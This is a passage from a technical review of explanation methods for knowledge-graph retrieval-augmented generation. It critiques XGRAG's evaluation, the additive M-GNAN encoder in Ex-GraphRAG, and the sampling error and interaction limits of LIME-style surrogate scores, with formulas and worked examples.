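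The best result is 0.66 for nodes in the top 10%, which is far above chance, so XGRAG is clearly good at ranking entities that resemble the answer near the top. But in the top 50%, none of the four methods did much better than a random ranking, and words did far worse. Uninformative scores should give results near chance, so the results for words suggest that RAG-Ex ranked them roughly backwards, or that the program counted ties or repeated words in an unusual way. Either would make the word-level baseline a weak comparison for XGRAG.

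Scores for different units are also hard to compare. F1 depends on the share of components that count as relevant. If 45% of the nodes were relevant, a method that marked every node as important would get an F1 of 0.62, the same as XGRAG. The comparison doesn't include this share for nodes or words. MRR depends on the length of the list, as Li and colleagues point out. A random ranking gets an MRR of about 0.46 with five sentences, 0.17 with 21 nodes and 0.02 with 300 words.

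RAG-Ex had a much higher F1, 0.77, against the human marks that Sudhi and colleagues used. The questions and models also differed, but the gap shows that the method's F1 depends on how it is tested.

### Results from a single story

Li and colleagues ran several further tests only on "Goldilocks and the Three Bears". Unless the table lists another model, they used LLaVA-7B, a small model that can also read images.

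| Test | Variant | F1 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | With merging | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Merging | Without merging | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Perturbation | Delete a node | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Perturbation | Delete an edge | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Perturbation | Replace with a synonym | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Model | LLaVA-7B | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Model | Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Model | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.79 |
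| Model | Gemma-3-4B | 0.44 | 0.53 |

If the test used only the five listed questions, one question could change an average by up to 0.2. Deleting edges gave an F1 of 0.32 on this story but 0.52 over the whole test set, so results also vary between stories. Li and colleagues call the results robust across models, which seems generous for a range of 0.44 to 0.71. In another test on this story, XGRAG's advantage over RAG-Ex was largest for questions that require inference, where its MRR was more than double RAG-Ex's. The appendix lists two such questions for the story.

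Merging duplicates should help because it removes one kind of redundancy, but the evidence is inconsistent. In a separate test on the same story with the same model, Li and colleagues varied how similar two entities must be before the program merges them. At a threshold of 1.0, almost nothing should merge, so F1 should be close to the 0.41 in the table. But they report an F1 of 0.794 for thresholds of 0.65 and above, and at least 0.694 at every threshold tested.

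F1 was highest, at about 0.828, for thresholds between 0 and 0.3. Even unrelated names often have a similarity above 0.3, so these settings may have merged much of the graph into one node. That would make the explanation useless but could raise F1. In a graph with a single node, that node scores 1 if deleting it changes the answer, and F1 is perfect if its text also resembles the answer. Li and colleagues chose 0.7 because it gave better rankings, which seems wise.

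The XGRAG paper attributes node deletion's success to how much information it removes. But a larger change doesn't necessarily give a more accurate score, and the ground truth may favour nodes because many answers are just the name of an entity. Replacing a name with a synonym tests something different from deletion. If the program renames "Gold Watch" to "Golden Timepiece" and the model copies the new name into its answer, the score rises although the meaning is the same.

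### Central nodes

Li and colleagues also checked whether XGRAG gives high scores to central nodes. They measured centrality by a node's number of edges and by PageRank, which is higher for nodes with links from other high-ranking nodes. They kept only the statistically significant correlations, most of which were strong, particularly for the number of edges.

The selection largely guarantees this. A rank correlation must be at least about 0.43 to be significant in a graph of 21 nodes, and about 0.65 in a graph of ten. Li and colleagues call a correlation weak if it is 0.4 or less, so no weak correlation could pass the test in graphs of this size. They also ignore the sign, so a strong negative correlation, which would contradict their hypothesis, counts as strong.

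Some positive correlation is also likely because deleting a node deletes its edges, so deleting a well-connected node removes more of the prompt. A correlation that arises this way doesn't show that the model needed the well-connected nodes.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, tested how models handle central but irrelevant nodes. For a question about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris, they added well-connected entities such as Europe and the EU to the graph. These entities would rank high on any measure of centrality, but the correct answer doesn't depend on them. An explanation method that gave them high scores would be wrong unless those entities had influenced the model's answer.

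### A better standard

Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on semantic similarity may bias their evaluation. They propose using advanced language models as judges and collecting datasets in which people rate each component's relevance.

A judge or an annotator would probably recognize that Orrin Lab matters, which would be an improvement. But they can assess only which facts ought to matter. Even the model that gave the answer is poor at identifying which facts affected it, and a judge examining another model's answer has no obvious advantage. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama-3.1-70B had to name the document whose removal would change its decision the most. Its choice matched the measured leave-one-out effects for only 26% of 200 questions.

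*GRACE* offers a different standard because its graphs come with known supporting paths. Pham and colleagues took questions with matching database queries, ran the queries on Wikidata, and recorded the triples that led to each answer. Every triple on the path counts as necessary, including those that don't resemble the answer. The benchmark has 4,028 questions, each with an intact graph and four altered ones. One of the altered graphs lacks a necessary link, so the correct response is that there isn't enough information.

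The results show why relevance is a poor substitute for necessity. Pham and colleagues trained a small network to mark the facts relevant to the question for the language model. This improved accuracy on every kind of graph that still supported an answer, but lowered it from 55.4% to 47.4% on graphs with a missing link. The remaining facts were still relevant, and marking them made the model more likely to answer even though the graph no longer supported an answer.

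Knowing the path doesn't establish what influenced the model either. Without the hints, the model responded incorrectly to almost 45% of the graphs with a missing link, so it must often have guessed or answered from memory. About 99% of those graphs also contained an entity labelled "Unknown", which may have unintentionally helped the model with the rest by revealing that something was missing.

The effect of deleting a component is still the most direct evidence of its influence. KG-SMILE's scores could be checked by comparing the effects of deleting top-scoring components with those of deleting random ones. XGRAG's scores already come from single deletions, so the same check would require deleting two or three components together. On *GRACE*, where each answer is one of four options, the experimenter could also check whether changes in cosine similarity correspond to changes in the chosen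 option.

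## Ex-GraphRAG: exact scores from an additive graph encoder

KG-SMILE and XGRAG change the input to a finished system to find out what mattered. Ex-GraphRAG, which Kor Sade and colleagues published in May 2026, instead rebuilds the graph encoder, the network that turns the retrieved subgraph into a vector for the language model. The rebuilt encoder's output is a sum with one term per entity, and each term is that entity's score. The scores are exact only for the encoder, and they can be a poor guide to the effect of deleting an entity.

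### How message passing mixes nodes

Ex-GraphRAG modifies *G-Retriever* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024), which also uses both text and a soft prompt. G-Retriever's encoder is a message-passing network, which applies a non-linear function each time it updates a node from its neighbours. It runs four rounds by default, so a node's vector can contain information from nodes four steps away. The encoder then averages the node vectors, and a projection network turns the average into the soft prompt.

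The non-linear function makes it hard to divide a node's value among its neighbours. In the Vela graph without the direct statement of where she is based, Orrin Lab is the only link between Vela and Tamsk. If the lab's new value is $\max(0,\,v+t-4)$, where $v$ and $t$ come from Vela and Tamsk and both equal 3, the result is 2. Removing either neighbour reduces it to 0, so each seems responsible for the whole amount. Shapley values would give each neighbour 1, but the network never calculated those shares. Later rounds then pass the combined value on to other nodes.

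### A sum over nodes

The replacement encoder is based on generalized additive models, statistical models that predict a quantity by adding up separate curves, one for each input feature. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024) extended the idea to graphs in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*. Their network, GNAN, scores each feature of each node separately and weights the results by distance in the graph.

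Entities in a KG-RAG system usually have embeddings of several hundred numbers, and no single number means anything by itself. Kor Sade and colleagues therefore score the whole embedding at once, and call this version M-GNAN. The contribution of node $j$ is

$$c_j=f(x_j)\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_i(d_{ij})}\,\rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\right)$$

and the encoder's output is the sum of all the $c_j$. Here $x_j$ is the node's embedding, $d_{ij}$ is the number of edges on the shortest path between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $n_i(d_{ij})$ is the number of nodes at that distance from $i$. Training determines both $f$, which scores an embedding, and $\rho$, which sets how much influence remains at each distance. Both can be non-linear, but $f$ only ever sees one node at a time.

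For the path Vela – Orrin Lab – Tamsk, suppose $f$ gives 2, 0.1 and 3 for the three nodes in order. Let $\rho$ be 1 at distance zero, 0.5 at one step, 0.2 at two steps and 0 for nodes with no path between them. Vela's weight is 1.45, the sum of 1 from itself, 0.5/2 from Orrin Lab and 0.2 from Tamsk. The 0.5 is divided by two because Orrin Lab has two nodes at distance one.

| Node | $f(x_j)$ | Distance weight | Contribution | Fall in the output if deleted |
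|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vela | 2 | 1.45 | 2.90 | 2.80 |
| Orrin Lab | 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.45 |
| Tamsk | 3 | 1.45 | 4.35 | 4.30 |

The contributions add up to exactly the encoder's output, 7.45. But deleting Orrin Lab lowers the output by 2.45, about twelve times the lab's contribution. Without the lab there is no path between Vela and Tamsk, so their contributions fall to 2 and 3. Deleting an end node also has a small side effect, because it changes how many nodes share a given distance.

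An exact contribution is therefore not a leave-one-out effect, even inside the encoder. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that the exact scores from its own additive network don't estimate the causal effect of a deletion.

M-GNAN's formula also has no term for relations, so the encoder can't distinguish "works at" from "was expelled from", and the method can't score a relation or a triple. Distances don't fully describe a graph's shape either. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues describe two six-node graphs in which every node has three neighbours and two nodes at distance two. Only one of the graphs contains triangles, but GNAN must produce the same output for both if their nodes have the same features.

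Another test checked whether GNAN's scores could find small house-shaped patterns planted in artificial graphs. Its AUCs on two datasets were 0.71 and 0.45. GNNExplainer, which learns a mask for an already trained network, got 0.94 and 0.72 when applied to a conventional network. But GNAN also predicted much less accurately than that network on both datasets, and exact scores for a model that missed the pattern shouldn't highlight it, so the lower AUCs don't necessarily count against built-in explanation.

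The test may also be flawed, because the paper's formula for GNAN's score adds up what a node receives from the others (1.35 for Orrin Lab) instead of what it contributes (0.20). If the experiment used that formula, it tested a different score from the one in Ex-GraphRAG.

### Accuracy on STaRK-Prime

Kor Sade and colleagues compared M-GNAN with three message-passing encoders (GAT, GCN and GIN) on STaRK-Prime. This is the biomedical part of *STaRK* (2024), a benchmark for retrieval from knowledge bases that combine text with relations. They trained each encoder together with Llama 3.1 8B. Single-hop retrieval follows edges for one step, and multi-hop retrieval follows them for three. The table gives Hits@1, the share of questions for which the system's first answer is correct.

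| Encoder | Single-hop retrieval | Multi-hop retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.297 | 0.282 |
| GCN | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| GIN | 0.292 | 0.341 |
| M-GNAN | 0.285 | 0.293 |

An additive encoder seems to perform only slightly worse with single-hop retrieval, where M-GNAN is 1.2 percentage points behind GAT. That gap may be noise, since the paper gives no error bars. *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied G-Retriever on another dataset and found that evaluating the same trained system twice changed Hits@1 by about one point.

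With multi-hop retrieval, M-GNAN roughly matches GAT and GCN but trails GIN by 4.8 points. Kor Sade and colleagues attribute the gap to GIN's greater ability to distinguish graph structures, which matters more in large subgraphs. Their explanation is plausible, but repeated training runs would make it more convincing.

### Keeping only the top 25 nodes

The pruning test used M-GNAN's scores to choose which entities to describe to the language model. One version kept only the 25 highest-scoring entities. Another kept the whole subgraph but moved those 25 to the front and marked them.

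| What the text contains | Single-hop Hits@1 | Multi-hop Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole subgraph | 0.285 | 0.293 |
| Whole subgraph, top 25 marked | 0.289 | 0.283 |
| Top 25 only | 0.257 | 0.212 |

Pruning lowered Hits@1 by 9.8% in relative terms with single-hop retrieval and by 27.6% with multi-hop retrieval. Marking the top 25 made little difference, so knowing which entities had high scores didn't noticeably help the language model.

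Kor Sade and colleagues explain the losses by what they call a semantic-structural mismatch. They argue that a few high-scoring entities dominate the encoder's output, but the language model can't reason well without the low-scoring "bridge nodes" that connect them. In the abstract, they attribute the loss of up to 28% to removing these nodes.

The evidence for this is one question, which asks for tablets or capsules that act on the protein MAPK1. The proteins MAPK1 (0.252), MAPK14 (0.234) and MAP3K4 (0.114) together had about 60% of the total importance. Most of the other entities in the subgraph of about 200 scored below 0.02. When the researchers drew only the top ten entities and their immediate neighbours, the graph broke into separate pieces. They identified drug classes, pathways and protein families as the missing connections between these pieces.

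This shows that low-scoring entities can connect high-scoring ones, but not that the missing connections caused the errors. Keeping 25 of the 200 entities removes the other 175, whether or not they connect anything, and some of the removed entities may be correct answers. The question asks for drugs, but the three highest-scoring entities are proteins. If a correct drug ranked below 25th, pruning deleted it from the text.

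The larger loss with multi-hop retrieval is also inconclusive, because multi-hop subgraphs are bigger and a fixed limit of 25 removes a larger share of them. Keeping only a few nodes would also disconnect almost any sparse graph, and there is no comparison with a random selection.

A better experiment would compare deleting only the bridge nodes with deleting the same number of low-scoring nodes that connect nothing. It could also keep the top 25 nodes and restore the shortest paths between them. If the bridge explanation is right, restoring those paths should recover more accuracy than adding the same number of other low-scoring nodes.

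*Why Neighborhoods Matter* provides somewhat more direct evidence and includes the kind of control that the Ex-GraphRAG test lacks. It tested a language model that explores the graph on its own. Deleting the cited entities cut the number of correct answers from 19 to 9 out of 25, while deleting the same number of other entities at random left about 21 correct.

When the same study kept only the cited entities, correct answers fell from 20 to 7 and from 18 to 6 in two versions of the system with strict citation rules. Restoring the other entities and their links, but not their passages, raised the counts to 15 and 16. The unrestricted version changed much less, falling from 19 to 17 and then rising to 18. These results suggest that uncited entities can matter even without their text. However, a model that has to walk through a graph needs the links more than one that receives the whole subgraph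 in its prompt.

With perturbation methods, a low individual score doesn't mean a component is safe to delete, as the zero leave-one-out effects in the original Vela graph showed. M-GNAN's scores have the further problem that a node can score near zero even when deleting it alone would do a lot of damage. Anyone who wants to prune a graph should delete the whole proposed set at once and check the answers.

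### What "exact" covers

M-GNAN's contributions add up exactly to the encoder's output, but there are several steps between that output and the answer.

The first complication is that an encoder for a language model normally produces many numbers, while a ranking requires one per node. In a public implementation, PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.contrib.nn.models.mgnan*, each node's contribution has a separate value for every output channel. The method of combining these values can change the ranking. A node that contributes (3, −3) ranks below one that contributes (1, 1) if we add the values, but above it if we use the length of the vector. The Ex-GraphRAG paper doesn't explain how the channels were combined.

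The encoder's output then passes through a non-linear projection network, so the soft prompt that reaches the language model is no longer a sum of contributions from separate nodes. The language model combines this soft prompt with the question and the subgraph's text, which M-GNAN doesn't score. An entity could therefore have almost no influence through the encoder and still determine the answer because its name appears in that text.

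In G-Retriever, the text seems to carry nearly all the information. Di Francesco and colleagues found that G-Retriever's soft prompts were almost the same for every question, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.985 in every configuration they tested. The encoder's outputs before projection had a similarity of only 0.42 to 0.69, so most of the variation disappeared in the projection network.

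They then changed the input to a trained system without retraining it. With Llama-2-7B, replacing the soft prompt with one from a different graph lowered accuracy by about one point or less on three benchmarks, while removing the text lowered it by 19 to 51 points. Deleting the soft prompt's content severely reduced accuracy, but a learned vector that never depended on any graph worked as well as the real encoder. The soft prompt apparently gave the model a general instruction about the task rather than facts from the graph.

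He et al. had earlier removed the graph encoder from G-Retriever and seen Hits@1 on the WebQSP dataset fall from 70.5% to 54.6%. They took this as evidence that the encoder and the text complement each other. But a constant learned vector reached 71.3% in the later study, so the encoder's benefit may have had little to do with the graph.

We don't know whether the same thing happens in Ex-GraphRAG, because Di Francesco and colleagues didn't test M-GNAN or STaRK-Prime. Their results also include an exception, in which swapping the graph behind the soft prompt lowered a different language model's accuracy on one benchmark by 4.5 points. GIN's advantage with multi-hop retrieval likewise suggests that the encoder can matter. But if Ex-GraphRAG's soft prompts are nearly constant, its scores exactly describe something that barely affects the answer. Swapping the soft prompts between questions would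 test this directly.

### The case for building explanations in

Kor Sade and colleagues argue that approximate explanations aren't good enough for auditing. GNNExplainer and sampled Shapley values estimate how a network behaves, but the estimates aren't guaranteed to match what the network computes. Attention weights are easy to read but often disagree with other measures of influence. M-GNAN's scores need no estimation and come from the same run that produces the encoder's output.

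According to the paper, the scores should also help locate errors. If an answer is wrong and the high scores belong to irrelevant entities, the developer should examine the encoder or the retrieved subgraph. If the high scores belong to the right entities, the fault is probably in a later step. This is useful, but a good approximate explanation of a message-passing encoder might allow the same diagnosis. The paper doesn't compare M-GNAN's scores with any post-hoc method.

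Bechler-Speicher and colleagues argue that a user can inspect GNAN as a whole instead of one prediction at a time. For a model that predicts whether molecules cause mutations, they plotted one curve for distance and one value for each of 14 types of atom. Together with a constant, those plots describe the entire model. If they linked calcium to mutations, a user who knew that calcium doesn't cause them could see the mistake and correct it. M-GNAN loses most of this advantage, because nobody can plot a function of an embedding with hundreds of dimensions. *Graph Mixing Additive Networks* describes grouping features as a way to trade interpretability for expressive power.

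The main defense of perturbation is that it can test the whole system as it stands. Ex-GraphRAG requires a new encoder and further training of the language model, so it explains the new system rather than the one a company already uses. Deleting a graph component before the text and vector routes split measures its combined effect through both routes, including everything the language model does afterwards.

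Some post-hoc scores are exact. If the model always gives the same response score for the same input, a leave-one-out effect is the exact difference between two measurements. Post-hoc scores become approximate when a surrogate model replaces those measurements or a method samples only some of the masks.

Kor Sade and colleagues object that a post-hoc method might give bridge nodes moderate scores, which would hide whether these nodes contribute information themselves or only connect nodes that do. The objection is fair if the goal is to understand the encoder, but a moderate or high score is the right result for deciding what to delete, as Orrin Lab's 2.45 shows.

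A developer with an additive encoder could also combine the two approaches by deleting the ten highest-scoring entities one at a time, and then the nodes that connect them. This would show whether those entities matter to the final answer, and it would take far fewer runs than testing all 200 entities.

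## How far local regression explanations can be trusted: repeated runs, sampling and interactions

M-GNAN gives the same scores every time, but KG-SMILE and ContextCite rely on random deletions, so a second run on the same question can give a different explanation. Most research on this problem concerns LIME applied to tables and images, but much of it applies to graphs too.

### Runs that disagree

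*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) used LIME to explain how a neural network predicted sepsis from hospital records. There were 600 features, and each explanation used 1,000 altered inputs. Two runs gave the same top feature only 37% of the time for one patient and 31% for another. The average Jaccard overlap between the two runs' top five features was 0.26 for the first patient and 0.18 for the second.

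S-LIME, their remedy, keeps sampling until the order settles. The Lasso adds features to the surrogate one at a time, choosing whichever correlates best with what the surrogate hasn't yet explained. At each step, S-LIME tests whether the gap between the two leading candidates is larger than chance would produce. If the test statistic is $z$ and the test requires $z_\alpha$, the estimated number of samples needed is

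$$n'=n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z}\right)^2$$

With 100 masks, a statistic of 1 and a required value of 1.64, S-LIME would need about 270 masks. On the sepsis data, with a limit of 100,000 samples, every run ranked the same feature first, and the overlap for the top five rose to 1.00 and 0.78.

Few people could afford 100,000 answers from a language model. More sampling also can't rank components that are equally important, such as the two links of a chain when the answer needs both. S-LIME would keep sampling until it reached its limit and then rank them at random, but it would be better to report a tie.

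Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, tried to get more from small samples by starting with a guess about each coefficient. In the simplest case, the result is a weighted average:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\frac{m\,\mu_0+n\,\hat\beta}{m+n}$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the guess, $\hat\beta$ is the coefficient from $n$ runs, and $m$ expresses confidence in the guess as a number of runs. If $m$ and $n$ are both 20, the guess halves the random variation. But if the true coefficient is 0.6 and the guess is 0, the result still averages 0.3 however often the experimenter repeats the procedure. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad guess can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

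LIME's explanations of house-price predictions agreed poorly across repeated runs when they used fewer than about 200 samples. BayLIME did no better when its initial guess for each weight was zero and it estimated its confidence from the data. KG-SMILE's Bayesian ridge option works the same way, so it probably wouldn't make explanations from 20 perturbations any more reliable. For a graph, a useful initial guess might come from explanations of similar questions. Using each triple's similarity to the answer would be riskier, since it would build the bias in XGRAG's evaluation into the scores.

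### The standard error of a coefficient

An experimenter can estimate the sampling error without repeating the whole explanation. Suppose each mask keeps each component independently with probability one half. A coefficient is then close to the difference between two averages, one over the roughly $n/2$ masks that keep the component and one over the rest. If the scores scatter around the surrogate's predictions with standard deviation $\sigma$, each average has variance $2\sigma^2/n$, so the standard error is

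$$\text{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

This assumes far more masks than components. With fewer masks, the columns of the regression correlate by chance, which adds error. Replacing $n$ with $n-d-2$, where $d$ is the number of components, gives a rough correction. For $\sigma=0.2$:

| Masks | Simple formula | Corrected for ten components |
|---|---|---|
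| 20 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 32 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 128 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With 20 masks and ten components, a coefficient estimated at 0.2 could have a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5. Halving the error takes four times as many masks.

Looking only at the top of the ranking makes this worse. Suppose a graph has 20 components, none of which affects the answer, and the experimenter runs 40 masks. The corrected standard error is about 0.09, and the largest of the 20 coefficients will typically be about 0.18 by chance. That component would look decisive on a chart scaled to its longest bar.

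The experimenter can estimate $\sigma$ from the surrogate's errors by dividing the sum of their squares by $n-d-1$ and taking the square root. This requires more than $d+1$ masks, since with fewer the surrogate can fit the data perfectly and leave no errors to measure. The formula doesn't cover the Lasso, but refitting the Lasso to random resamples of the masks gives a similar estimate without new calls to the language model.

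### Getting more from the same runs

A simple way to reduce the error is to run each mask together with its opposite, which deletes whatever the first one kept. When every component has a 50% chance of deletion, this exactly cancels the error that pairwise interactions add to the coefficients. In the Vela example, it would halve the number of masks needed for a given precision.

Randl and colleagues tested paired masks on retrieved text. They used five documents at a time, which allow only 32 subsets, so they could compare each estimate with the exact Shapley values. Their preferred method, which averages many regressions fitted to small samples of the same model runs, came closest to the exact values, while a single regression on paired masks varied least between repetitions. A test of stability alone, like KG-SMILE's, can therefore favour a less accurate method.

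### Noise from the model's own wording

Some of the surrogate's prediction errors come from interactions that a linear model can't represent. The rest arise because the language model words its answer differently from one run to the next.

The experimenter measures the second source by running the intact graph several times. Suppose five new answers have similarities of 0.97, 0.91, 0.99, 0.94 and 0.96 to the original. Their mean is 0.954 and their standard deviation is about 0.03. If the answer after deleting a triple has a similarity of 0.93, the apparent effect is 1 − 0.93 = 0.07. But this answer is only about 0.02 below the intact graph's mean, which is less than one standard deviation.

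The original answer has a similarity of 1 to itself, but a new answer generated from the same graph usually scores lower. Measuring effects as drops from 1 therefore exaggerates all of them. XGRAG's raw score has this bias whenever its answers vary.

The repeated runs also show whether reducing randomness would help. If $\sigma$ is 0.2 and the wording noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, the noise accounts for only about 2% of the variance in the surrogate's errors, so lowering the temperature would barely improve the coefficients. Repeating runs on a few heavily damaged graphs is also worthwhile, because the model's answers may vary more when important facts are missing.

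Once the experimenter knows the noise level, further runs should use new masks. Rerunning the same mask averages out the noise but leaves the error from interactions, while a new mask reduces both. Scoring the original answer, as ContextCite does, avoids the noise.

### How the kernel can hide a component

Some errors persist however many samples the experimenter takes. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the values that LIME's coefficients approach when it explains a linear function of numerical data. This version of LIME doesn't use the numbers directly. It records only whether each altered value falls in the same quarter of the data as the original. In simpler notation than theirs, the coefficient approaches

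$$\beta_j=a_j\big(\bar x_j^{\text{in}}-\bar x_j^{\text{out}}\big)$$

where $a_j$ is the true slope, and the two averages cover altered values inside and outside that quarter, weighted by the kernel.

The two features are equally important in the function $10x_1-10x_2$. With a kernel width of 1, LIME gave them coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ was about 0 because the two weighted averages happened to be equal. LIME still reported $x_1$, so a user could not tell from the output that a feature was missing. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that coefficients can also vanish in a version closer to the standard software.

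A mask has no quarters, so this exact cancellation can't occur when the experimenter deletes triples. If the effects of the triples simply add up, every kernel gives the same coefficients. But interactions can produce a similar result. Suppose keeping triple $a$ raises the score by 0.3 when triple $b$ is present, and lowers it by 0.5 when $b$ is missing, because $a$ is misleading by itself. If each deletion divides a mask's weight by $r$, the coefficient of $a$ is

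$$\beta_a=0.8\,\frac{r}{1+r}-0.5$$

This gives a coefficient of −0.1 with equal weights ($r=1$) and 0.22 with $r=9$. At $r=5/3$ the coefficient is exactly 0, although $a$ changes the score under every mask. Reporting the coefficients for two or three kernels would show this dependence on the weights without requiring new runs.

### When almost no sample counts

A very narrow kernel causes a different problem. In tests on wine data, *s-LIME* (2022) found that LIME set every coefficient to zero when the kernel width was 0.1. The default width is 0.75.

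*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) explains how this happens with images. In its formula, with a kernel width of 0.25, deleting one of 20 patches reduces a sample's weight to about $10^{-7}$, and deleting ten reduces it to about $10^{-70}$. LIME deletes about half the patches in a typical sample, so almost all its samples have negligible weight. The ridge penalty then outweighs the data and pulls the coefficients towards zero. Even with 2,000 samples, the overlap between the top 20 patches in different runs was only about 0.4.

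Tan and colleagues propose drawing samples near the original instead of drawing them everywhere and ignoring most of them. A kernel that divides the weight by $r$ for each deletion has the same effect as keeping each component with probability $r/(1+r)$ and weighting all masks equally. For $r=9$, this keeps 90% of the components on average. By the usual formula for effective sample size, one mask drawn this way is equivalent to about 140 masks drawn by coin toss if there are ten components, and about 20,000 if there are 20.

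Staying close to the original graph still has a cost, because each component is rarely absent. For a general probability $p$ of keeping a component, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}\approx\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

For the same $\sigma$, keeping 90% of the components therefore takes about 2.8 times as many masks as keeping half.

Tan and colleagues report that their method gave stable explanations with only 200 to 400 samples, even at a width of 0.25. But at that width, their formula gives a patch about a one in nine million chance of being deleted in each draw. If the software followed the formula, nearly every sample was the intact image, and the runs agreed because they contained almost no deletions.

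### Graphs that the retriever would never return

The language model may respond oddly to a graph with parts deleted simply because the graph looks unusual. In image explanations, the software has to replace deleted patches with something, and the choice affects the result. Tan and colleagues note that if the software paints the patches black, important parts of the picture that were already black may seem not to matter.

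A deleted triple needs no filler in its place, since a retriever could plausibly have returned one triple fewer. Deleting half the triples at random is more disruptive. In a chain of ten triples, only 55 of the 1,024 possible masks leave a single connected piece, so about 95% leave fragments or nothing. If all ten triples share a central entity, however, every mask that keeps at least one triple leaves a connected graph.

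Whether the perturbed graphs are unnatural also depends on the retriever. A retriever that scores triples separately may routinely give the language model disconnected fragments, while one that always returns a connected subgraph normally never does.

Replacing each deleted triple with one from an unrelated question keeps the prompt's length and format the same. Canedo found that swapping irrelevant triples hardly affected accuracy, so they should make good filler. A particular one may still distract the model, so the experimenter can use several and average the results, but chains broken by the deletion stay broken. Replacing a triple with a false version preserves the chain, but it tests something different from deletion.

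Deleting a connected subgraph confines the damage to one region. The experimenter gets one score for the whole region, and the rest of the graph may still split if the region was in the middle. Deleting from the outside in avoids the split but creates a problem with credit. Take a chain of three triples starting at the entity in the question, and suppose the answer needs all three. If the remaining triples must stay connected to that entity, only four masks are possible:

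| Triples kept | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| First | 0 |
| First and second | 0 |
| All three | 1 |

A linear regression fits these scores perfectly with coefficients of 0, 0 and 1. It gives all the credit to the last triple, although the answer needs the other two just as much. The graphs are natural, but the experiment can't separate the triples' contributions.

None of these designs is best for every purpose. It is reasonable to start with plain deletion and repeat part of the experiment with filler. If the two sets of coefficients agree, the shorter prompt probably isn't distorting them. The experimenter can also record how many disconnected pieces each mask leaves and check whether the surrogate's errors are larger for more fragmented graphs.

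### What a linear surrogate does with interactions

A linear surrogate usually detects the members of a chain, but it understates their importance. Mardaoui and Garreau calculated LIME's coefficients for a text classifier that responds only if $k$ particular words are all present. For a long text and a wide kernel, the coefficient of each of these words exceeds that of an irrelevant word by about

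$$\frac{6}{(k+1)(k+2)}$$

This gives 1 for a single word, 0.5 for two, 0.3 for three and 0.2 for four. The score for four is slightly better than the 0.125 from coin-toss deletions, because LIME's text version produces more nearly complete samples. A reader can't tell from either score that the four parts work only together.

A more general result comes from Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*. For components that are either present or absent, and with only pairwise interactions, it reduces to

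$$\beta_i=\Delta_i-(1-p)\sum_{j\ne i}I_{ij}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the leave-one-out effect, $p$ is the probability of keeping each component, and $I_{ij}$ is the interaction between components $i$ and $j$. If two facts can replace each other, each has a leave-one-out effect of 0 and their interaction is −1. If the answer needs both, the effect is 1 and the interaction is +1. At $p=0.5$, all four facts get a coefficient of 0.5, so the coefficient alone can't distinguish a substitute from a link in a chain.

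### Measuring pairs

The direct solution is to add a term for every pair to the regression:

$$f(z)\approx\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_i z_i+\sum_{i<j}\beta_{ij}z_iz_j$$

$\beta_{ij}$ is then negative for substitutes and positive for facts that are needed together. But 20 components have 190 pairs, for a total of 211 coefficients, and 50 components have 1,225 pairs. The pair terms are also noisier. With coin-toss masks, each compares four groups of about $n/4$ runs, so its standard error is about $4\sigma/\sqrt n$, twice that of an ordinary coefficient in a linear surrogate. Matching that coefficient's precision takes four times as many masks.

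An experimenter who cares about only a few components can measure their interactions by deletion:

$$I_{ij}=f(\text{all})-f(\text{without }i)-f(\text{without }j)+f(\text{without both})$$

Five components have ten pairs, so this takes 16 runs in total if the model's answers don't vary. The five should be chosen by regression, because leave-one-out effects would miss the substitutes. For Vela, deleting $t_3$ together with $t_1$ would show that the two routes can replace each other.

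Pairwise interaction terms can miss redundancy among more than two components. If the graph contains three copies of a fact, deleting any two of them has no effect, so every pairwise interaction measured this way is 0. Pairwise terms should still be the first thing to try on a retrieved graph, because they're easy to interpret and the graph suggests which pairs to test. KGRAG-Ex, KG-SMILE and XGRAG don't report any pairwise terms.

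### Searching for larger interactions

*SPEX* (2025) looks for interactions of any size, on the assumption that only a few matter. It writes each component as $s_i=+1$ if present and $s_i=-1$ if deleted, and expresses the response score as a sum of products:

$$f(s)=\sum_{S}F(S)\prod_{i\in S}s_i$$

The sum covers every set $S$ of components, and $F(S)$ is called a Fourier coefficient. For an answer that needs two facts, the score is $(1+s_1+s_2+s_1s_2)/4$, and the $s_1s_2$ term is the interaction. Twenty components have about a million products, so SPEX is designed to find the few large coefficients without running every mask. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), SPEX can handle about 1,000 features.

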